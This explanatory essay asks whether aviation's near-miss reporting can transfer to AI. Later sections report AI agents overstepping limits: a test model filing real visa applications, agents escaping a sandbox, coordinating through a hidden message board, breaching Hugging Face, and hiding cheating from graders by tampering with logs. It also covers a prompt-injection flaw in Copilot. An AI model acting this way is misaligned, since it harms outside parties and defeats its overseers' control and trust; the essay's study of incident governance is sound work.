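# Does near-miss learning transfer from aviation to AI? The arguments for and against

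## How aviation learns from near misses, and why AI researchers want to copy it

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when two aircraft pass too close or a crew descends too early but still clears the mountain. Civil aviation has been collecting reports of such events for half a century, and uses them to change charts, procedures and training before the same mistake kills someone. Researchers and lawmakers now want something similar for artificial intelligence. Whether the method can transfer depends on why it works in aviation and how well it works there.

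The American system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The aircraft was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. Air traffic control cleared the crew for the approach, the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the ground. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) reports that the United crew had described the incident through the airline's new anonymous internal reporting programme, and that United had warned its other pilots. TWA's pilots did not hear about it because airlines had no channel for sharing such warnings with each other.

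The story usually leaves out that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, already had much of the information that the crew who died had needed. United had also notified the FAA, and TWA had written to it in 1970 to complain that clearances of this kind were ambiguous.

The two flights also fit the terms that Wei and Heim (2025) use for AI in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to harm. At Dulles, the hazard was a chart that showed the altitude limits badly and a phrase that pilots and controllers understood differently. United's descent was a near miss and TWA's was a harm event. Wei and Heim call both incidents, but in aviation a crash is called an accident and only the less serious event is an incident.

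### What happens to a report

The FAA first ran a reporting programme itself. In the spring of 1975 it invited pilots and controllers to send in reports and offered them a limited waiver of punishment. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a paper on the programme's history, recounts that there were soon misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. So the FAA turned to NASA, which does aeronautical research and cannot take away anyone's licence. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and granting the immunity, and NASA reading the reports. Wei and Heim find a similar division in other industries. The same system can rarely both learn from mistakes and punish them, because the prospect of a fine discourages the people who know most from reporting.

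Suppose an airline pilot misreads a clearance and levels off at the wrong altitude, but no collision occurs. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper, with a strip at the top for name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen the report within five working days. If the report goes on to fuller analysis, they may phone the pilot to clarify something, and they combine multiple reports of the same event into one record. They remove every detail that could identify anyone, return the strip to the pilot and destroy the original report.

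The strip is the pilot's proof of having reported, and the proof is worth something. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine and suspend no licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
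- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the event, or of becoming aware of it.

Under the second condition, the protection covers near misses but not accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still on them.

ASRS has no power to fix hazards itself, so when its analysts see one that needs fixing, they alert whoever can fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, that ran in different directions on the pilots' and controllers' charts. An FAA office replied with a date by which the charts should be corrected. ASRS also publishes excerpts from other reports in a monthly newsletter and puts a selection of reports in a public database. In 2018, that selection was about 7% of the reports NASA received, according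 to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

Reports to ASRS sometimes lead to more than a corrected chart. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans idle conversation among the crew at critical stages of a flight. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. The case for it therefore rests more on such examples and the judgement of its users than on any measured fall in crashes.

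ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Because people choose whether to report, these totals can't reliably measure how often problems occur. Annual intake fell by about 40%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but this doesn't show that flying became safer, since the pandemic had grounded much of the traffic. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling. Voluntary reports are not a probability sample. NASA also doesn't verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns users. Researchers can learn from a report that a hazard exists and how a crew encountered it, but they need other data to learn how often crews encounter it.

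Congress charges a separate, independent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with establishing the cause or probable cause of every civil aviation accident and serious incident in the United States. Its investigators may spend a year on one event, using wreckage, flight recorders, radar tracks and public hearings, and they identify who failed. ASRS receives about 400 reports every working day and has only the accounts of the people who sent them. Neither can order a change, so the NTSB issues recommendations and ASRS issues alerts for others to act on.

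### Four steps, and a disputed ratio

A near miss improves safety only after four steps. Someone must recognise it as a near miss, which may not happen when the flight lands normally. Someone must report it to a body that can pass it on or compare it with others. Someone must explain what caused it. Finally, someone must apply the lesson to a chart, rule, design or habit to protect later flights. United's near miss at Dulles went through the first three steps and part of the fourth, but only within the airline.

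The main reason to study events that hurt nobody is that they are so common. Heinrich, a pioneer of occupational safety, estimated that there are about 300 near misses for every accident. Bird, using 1.5 million reported incidents, calculated that there are 600 events with no visible damage for every serious injury. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter on the strengths and weaknesses of reporting systems, gives both figures and describes the hopes people have based on them. Frequent events allow statistical comparisons that rare accidents do not, and a near miss can show which safeguard worked. Near misses are also cheap to study. When ASRS was handling about 30,000 reports a year, it cost about $3 million a year, or $100 a report.

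However, a ratio shows only that small events outnumber large ones. If the two have different causes, an organisation could eliminate its near misses and still have accidents at the same rate. The same chapter describes a study by Wright of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways. Wright compared the causes of near misses, such as a train sliding past its platform on a slippery rail, with those of unsafe acts, such as a driver testing the rails for grip at less than normal speed. Technical faults made up 21% of the causes of near misses and 1% of the causes of unsafe acts. Management and organisational failings made up 30% and 54% respectively.

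Two kinds of minor event on the same railways therefore had noticeably different causes, which weakens the case for treating all minor events as precursors to accidents. But Wright's comparison included no accidents, so it cannot settle whether near misses resemble them. Other work suggests they do. Van der Schaaf's preliminary data from the Dutch chemical industry supported the idea of shared causes, and Glauz, Bauer and Migletz found that traffic conflicts correlate with traffic accidents. The answer probably depends on the near miss. The United and TWA crews misread the same clearance on the same approach, so the connection between those two events is clear without a ratio.

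### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

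The helicopter was following a charted route along the river that crossed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying that route correctly, at 200 feet over the eastern bank, would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that tracking data showed airplanes and helicopters near the airport coming within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters in 944,179 commercial operations over the same period. In 85 of those encounters, the two aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

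Voluntary reports captured far fewer of these encounters. A review of one reporting programme for pilots, separate from ASRS, found about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, while tracking data showed some 4,700 encounters a year. Pilots would not have thought many of those encounters worth reporting, so underreporting explains only part of the gap. Pilots in the Army brigade involved had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash. Some helicopter crews may also never have known they were in a near miss, because a helicopter without a collision-warning system can set off the alarm in an airliner's cockpit while its own crew gets no alert.

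Controllers in the tower had nevertheless identified the problem. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or abolishing that stretch of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did not adopt it, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots", places where conflicts were likely, on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for traffic on the surface of an airport. An automatic system designed to detect risky encounters generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers, who were largely checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision.

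The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations in its statement of probable cause, alongside the FAA's placement of the route. The case is uncomfortable for anyone hoping to copy aviation, but it does not discredit near misses as evidence. The tower had identified a hotspot exactly where the collision later happened, so the minor events matched the disaster very closely. The failure was mostly in the fourth step. Fifty years after Dulles, with several reporting systems running and more data than anyone was looking at, the regulator again received a warning and did not act on it.

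The FAA took the stretch of route off its charts six weeks after the crash. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, so even aviation had no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close. In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*).

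### The proposals for AI

The best-known attempt to bring the aviation model to AI is an earlier paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020). McGregor complained that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes with AI because the field had no shared record of them. He noted that aviation deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and credited part of the decline to the practice of archiving and analysing past failures. It is hard to say how large a part, since cockpit equipment and training improved over the same decades.

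McGregor's answer was the AI Incident Database, a public, searchable archive that began with more than 1,000 press, trade and academic reports, grouped into numbered incidents. A company about to launch automatic translation can search it for "translate" and learn that police arrested a social media user after the user's "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". McGregor saw from the outset that aircraft accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI in any setting. The database therefore lets outside groups add their own categories as new kinds of failure appear.

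Compared with ASRS, it is closer to a record of accidents. It draws on what journalists and researchers have already published, and a failure that hurt nobody seldom makes the news. Shrishak (2023), a technology-policy researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objected that cataloguing media reports does not prevent incidents, and proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive near-miss system for AI, modelled on aviation's. Developers, designers and deployers would get incentives to share their near misses and what had kept each one from becoming serious.

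Anyone can submit a newspaper article to McGregor's database, and Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society. Shrishak's system would instead depend on reports from people who build and run AI systems, and they would first have to notice that something had nearly gone wrong.

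## Recognising an AI near miss and finding its cause

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which an AI model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's live website and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications and said the incident had not compromised its systems.

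Most people would probably call the stray visa application a near miss, but it is hard to say what harm it nearly caused. When two aircraft pass too close, the distance between them shows how near they came to colliding. There is no such measure for the visa application. The harm might have been wasted hours for consular staff, or a false record in a real person's name. An incomplete application might stall, or it might sit in a queue until an officer rejects it, and it's not obvious how to compare the two.

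### What counts as a near miss

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare current definitions of an AI incident and find that some require actual harm while others include potential harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database take the broader view and accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. The OECD, which wants its definition to serve as a global benchmark, reserves the word "incident" for events that lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It uses the term "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such an incident, a definition that Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) quote in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

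Wei and Heim instead arrange events by how far a risk has developed, from hazard to situation to near miss or harm event. The Dulles flights illustrated all of these except the situation, which arises when the system meets an outside environment that exposes the hazard. In the visa case, the hazard was a model that would look for another route when something blocked its task. The situation arose when the practice form was missing and the model could access the real one. The near miss occurred when the model submitted the real form.

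A week after Anthropic disclosed the case, three US agencies published another definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, breaks its operator's limits by doing something significant that nobody told it to do. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected.

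The same 20 applications are therefore an incident in the AI Incident Database (if its editors agree that harm was near), a hazard for the OECD, a near miss for Wei and Heim, and probably a control incident for the US agencies. The word "hazard" is especially easy to misread, because the OECD's definition can include an event, while Wei and Heim's covers only a condition of the system. Anyone who merged records based on both definitions would be counting different things together.

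Near misses are also hard to count. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model filed one application in May and 19 in August. These could be counted as 20 incidents, as two, or as one recurring failure. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count a failure that appears in many separate deployments of one model. A misleading chart can also lead many flight crews into the same error, but each crew has to make the mistake separately. A flawed model may be running in thousands of places at once, so the number of failures may depend as much on how widely people use it as on how faulty it is.

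The AI Incident Database has a partial answer, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) set out in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. Editors record one event as the incident and later ones as "variants" if they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. Under that rule, May's application would be the incident and August's 19 would be variants. This saves editors from investigating every repeat, but they can apply the rule only if they know the causes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates part of Anthropic's account, gives two triggers: the practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake. If some applications began one way and some the other, an editor could reasonably record two incidents.

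If someone had noticed the May application and treated it as a near miss, Anthropic could have blocked the route to the live website before August. Anthropic did not begin reviewing its models' actions until July.

Supporters of near-miss reporting can reply that a reporting system can open without a finished definition of a near miss. ASRS has run for half a century without an agreed measure of a close encounter. An AI reporting system could start with a list of behaviours and revise it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) already sorts events by what the model did: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access.

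The US agencies give examples too, including unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders. They also define a control near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. If the visa model had opened the live form and gone no further, that would seem to qualify. The definition is based on how close an event came to breaking a rule rather than how close it came to causing harm, and a company can see a broken rule in its own records. Pilots similarly report levelling off at the wrong altitude even when no other aircraft is nearby.

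For the most serious behaviours, a list of events can replace judgements about how close each one came to causing harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that three kinds of event should trigger escalation whether or not harm has followed: an AI system helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone extracts a model's weights, the numbers that make it work; or the developer loses control of the model. The paper's precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few people are ill.

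Revising the list later is also feasible, because the AI Incident Database has done something similar. Two years after its launch, its editors had a backlog of reports that described a risk but no event. At least nine were about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, with no known case of mistaken identity. McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category, the "issue", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

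A list covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, and words like "significant" let a company leave out awkward events. The US agencies also exclude actions that an attacker directed, so a reviewer has to know part of the cause before classifying an event. These problems will make it hard to compare near-miss totals between companies. They are a much weaker reason not to collect the reports, because ASRS was never useful for its totals either.

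### Harm with no event to report

Suppose a hiring tool slightly underrates applicants from one group. Over a year it may do serious damage, but an applicant can't detect the bias from a single rejection, and engineers don't see anything go wrong. Drawing on their experience with the AI Incident Database, Paeth and colleagues (2024) report that harms that matter only in aggregate are a persistent difficulty for anyone who indexes separate incidents.

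Gomez and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested their escalation procedure on ten cases. It worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear role, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It was harder to apply to harms that built up from many small ones. For example, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at its peak. One image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but all of them together would rate 4 or 5. The procedure caught this case because it lets reviewers group events with a common root cause and assess them together.

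Grouping helps less with what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, harms that continue at a low level across a large population without a beginning or an end. They cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell from one conversation whether a user would have been just as ill without the chatbot. The total doesn't show how much harm the chatbot caused either, since some of those people would have been ill anyway. An alarm triggered by the mere existence of such harm would sound constantly, but without any alarm, nobody will notice when the harm gets worse.

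Kasirzadeh (2025) extends the argument to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which adds an accumulative scenario to the familiar one where a very capable system causes a sudden disaster. In the accumulative scenario, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption interact over years and weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock. Thousands of incidents may occur along the way, but none of them looks like a near miss for the final collapse.

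Some gradual harms may also make people worse at noticing them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that after getting many good answers from an AI system, people rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. In their view, users then check its answers less and are more likely to miss a rare serious error. Their perspective piece doesn't estimate how common this is, but it cites experiments in which users often accepted wrong recommendations.

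The critics are largely right about aviation on this point. Near-miss reporting suits distinct events, and airports don't use it for diffuse harms such as aircraft noise, which they track with microphones.

Drug safety offers a better precedent. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. A single report that someone felt dizzy after taking a pill proves almost nothing, because people get dizzy for many reasons. But if dizziness makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug, the regulator has a reason to investigate. The proportional reporting ratio measures how unusual that share is. In an invented example for AI, a regulator collects complaints about chatbots and wants to know whether one of them, product A, makes its users dependent.

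| | Reports of dependence | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| Other products | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Dependence accounts for 4% of reports on product A (40 of 1,000) and 1% of reports on the others (100 of 10,000), so the ratio is 4. Evans, Waller and Davis, who set out the method for drugs in 2001, looked for a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a statistical test suggesting that chance was an unlikely explanation.

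The regulator doesn't need to know how many people use each product, which companies may not reveal. But because the ratio leaves out the number of users, a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that users of product A are four times as likely to become dependent. The ratio depends on what people choose to report, which can change even when the product doesn't. If product A had only 10 complaints of dependence among 970 reports, its ratio would be about 1. If a newspaper then ran a story about dependence on product A, and 30 users who would otherwise have kept quiet sent in complaints, the ratio would rise to 4. If the price of product A then went up and 3,000 people complained about that, the 40 complaints of dependence would be 1% of 4,000 reports, and the ratio would fall back to 1.

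A worse problem for AI is that the method compares products with one another, so it can't detect a harm that all of them cause equally. If every chatbot gradually made people less willing to trust genuine evidence, every ratio would stay near 1. The method also depends on someone suspecting the product, which the applicant rejected by the hiring tool has no reason to do.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies measure an ongoing harm in their own data, without waiting for complaints, and escalate when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks treat fraud this way, expecting some losses and raising the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. These measures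 overlap but differ, so nobody can combine the results yet.

Diffuse harm is therefore detectable in principle if somebody collects the right data. A regulator could use a tolerance or a reporting ratio to decide where to look, but not to explain why the harm was happening.

### Finding the cause

When an AI system does something harmful, the fault may lie with the model, the instructions, the tools it was using, the user, the company that deployed it, or several of these together. Existing databases seldom help to tell these apart. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 reports behind them. They accept that the database has fallen short of its original aim, because news coverage seldom includes enough technical detail for developers to learn from. Its editors have tried to fill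 the gap by recording public responses from those involved, but they had found responses to only 48 of the incidents, and a response can be just an acknowledgement.

Knowing who was responsible didn't reliably lead to a response either. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for action and legislation followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to AI failures than for studying the failures themselves. They also warn that its contents are a biased sample.

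At least one AI accident has been explained thoroughly. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed reports. Macrae (2022) used these to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones as well as technical ones. Such a thorough explanation was probably possible because transport already had accident investigators. There's no reason to think the car's software was unusually easy to understand.

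Ezell and colleagues propose a method for investigating AI agents in general. They take their approach from the study of human error, including a scheme that aviation uses to trace an unsafe act back through its immediate conditions to supervision and the organisation. For an AI agent, they look for three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, its standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
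- Contextual factors come from the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous task, a tool that doesn't work, or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
- Cognitive errors are failures to observe something, to understand it, to choose a suitable action or to carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use these as labels for what an agent visibly does, without assuming that it has a human-like mind.

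The visa case could involve all of them. Two factors were contextual: the practice form was unavailable, and the live internet was available. The model may have treated the real form as an acceptable substitute, which would be an error of understanding, or it may have identified the form as real and submitted it anyway, which would be an error of decision. Training that rewards finishing a task could have encouraged either error. The distinction matters because Anthropic could fix the practice page or cut off the internet within days, while a fault in training would need a different remedy and might show up in other tasks.

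An investigator needs three kinds of record to choose between such explanations. Activity logs contain the prompts, the web pages or other material the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions, with times. System documentation identifies the exact model version, its settings and any recent changes. Tool records show what the agent could do, what state each tool was in and what errors occurred. In the visa case, a tool record could show whether the practice page failed or the model closed it, and the written reasoning might show whether the model recognised that the second form was real.

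Without these records, outsiders have to guess at the cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. But outsiders can't properly judge the fix, because they can't tell from public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or did distinguish them and followed the hidden instructions anyway.

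Sometimes the company can't be sure of the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. Often no single company has all the records. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to be done.

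Aviation had to build its means of investigation too. In early 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight with no flight recorder on board. British investigators traced the failure to metal fatigue, partly by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a water tank until it split. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet problem, proposed a device to record the crew's speech and the instrument readings. Regulators began to require flight recorders only in the years that followed.

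AI agents have an advantage here because they can leave a written record of nearly everything they do, but searching that record is harder than creating it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it came across more transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January, so the evidence had existed for months before anyone read it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

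Those four cases also had mixed causes. In the tests, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Aviation investigators routinely name several causes for one crash, as the NTSB did for the collision over the Potomac, and a framework like Ezell's lets AI investigators do the same.

The comparison with flight recorders fails when an investigator wants to know why an agent acted as it did. A recorder measures the aircraft's altitude directly, but an agent's written reasoning is produced by the model and doesn't always match the process that led to the action. However, an investigator with the original model, settings and inputs can run an AI agent again, change one thing at a time and see whether the failure recurs, while aviation investigators can't repeat a flight with the same crew in the same conditions.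 Such reruns would provide the best evidence of cause in either field, at least where the investigator can also recreate the websites and tools that the agent was using.

Finding the cause of an AI near miss depends on someone having kept a full record of it. Accident investigators can recover a flight recorder from the wreckage, but an agent's logs stay with the companies that built or ran it. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If a near miss goes unnoticed for two months, as the false tip that another Anthropic test sent to the Philadelphia police did, a log kept for 30 days will already have been deleted.

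## Why AI companies may not report, and what might change that

A pilot who reports a mistake to ASRS gains some protection from punishment, but an AI company that records how its product hurt someone gains no protection, and the record may help that person sue. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives this legal risk as the main reason companies have not shared incidents as McGregor hoped when starting the AI Incident Database. A plaintiff must prove harm to win damages, and courts can order a company to hand over its incident records, which describe harm and often its causes. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. McGregor thinks courts may come to treat AI systems as defective products in the same way.

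Recording a near miss can create legal risk for a company, even though nobody was hurt and there are no damages to claim. If the same failure later injures someone, the record shows that the company knew about it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want those details as much as a safety researcher would. Wei and Heim add that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves even their own engineers with less to learn from.

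Competition also deters reporting. An airline can warn others about a misleading chart without revealing anything valuable to competitors, but an explanation of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it. Wei and Heim also note that the FAA runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. An AI engineer who reports a near miss to an outside body is usually reporting on an employer, with no union to help if the employer objects. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some whistleblowers, but according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, lawmakers weakened that protection before the governor signed the bill.

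Companies do share some information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how much they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

### Railways and hospitals

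The Federal Railroad Administration modelled its confidential programme for reporting close calls closely on ASRS, and had NASA run it. As of 2022, only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part. Wei and Heim report that some companies withdrew because they thought the programme was ineffective. The count may understate the programme's reach, since railroads vary greatly in size. Even so, having a neutral body receive reports was not enough to bring most companies in. Railroads also have strong unions, so the lack of unions can't be the whole problem for AI.

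Part of the reason may be that the railway programme depended on companies choosing to join, whereas a pilot can write to ASRS without the airline's approval. An AI programme that accepted reports from individual engineers could at least start without their employers' permission.

Health care had more success collecting reports than using them. Macrae, who later analysed the fatal self-driving car crash, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health care had copied how aviation collects reports more than how it learns from them. Fear of lawsuits matters in hospitals too. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit must hand over documents. The survey is weaker evidence than data on actual reporting would be, but it fits McGregor's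 explanation.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped and searched for the answers to the test.

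The warnings had begun in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. The agents had also begun leaving one another messages on an internal server meant for software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert during a hacking test. Staff traced the activity to agents using the server as a message board and as a way into the network, and advised that the test could continue.

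The server failed on 4 July because the agents overloaded it. The next day, security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff shut it down and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code.

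Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff investigated after a further internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July they connected the attack to their own test. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

The events of May and June were near misses that closely resembled what came later. Agents under test were already getting past their restrictions and helping one another to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May. The warning before the Dulles crash had failed to get from one airline to another, but this one failed to get between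 teams in the same company, and a legal promise to protect companies that report would probably not have fixed that.

On 6 July, a day after discovering that agents had taken over the server, OpenAI did tell the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. People who work in software security have long-established habits for reporting flaws, but not for reporting that agents are cooperating to escape their restrictions. Fixing the flaw did not stop the agents from finding another.

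Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Mission Local reports that their review covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Neither period includes May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the problem. As a result, outsiders know much more about what the agents did than about why people failed to act on the warnings.

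Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. By then Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI could hardly have avoided this scrutiny by staying silent, because Hugging Face had already made the breach public. But if nobody outside a company has noticed its near miss, the company could reasonably conclude that silence is safer.

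### What the law required

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's law, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if harm follows.

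The remaining kind requires no harm, but it has three conditions:

- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour;
- the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the breach arguably met the first two conditions and that the third would be the hardest to satisfy. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Evidence published on 26 August strengthens the case on deception, because OpenAI found that the models involved had sometimes tried to tamper with their own outputs or logs to hide cheating from automated graders. The third condition remains doubtful, although OpenAI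 called the incident a "warning shot".

Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because a company must judge whether an event shows that catastrophe has become more likely before it knows whether to report, while the state needs reports to make that same judgement. A required report need contain little more than the date and a brief summary. In California, the company must send it to the state within 15 days of discovery. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that this is not the same as telling the public.

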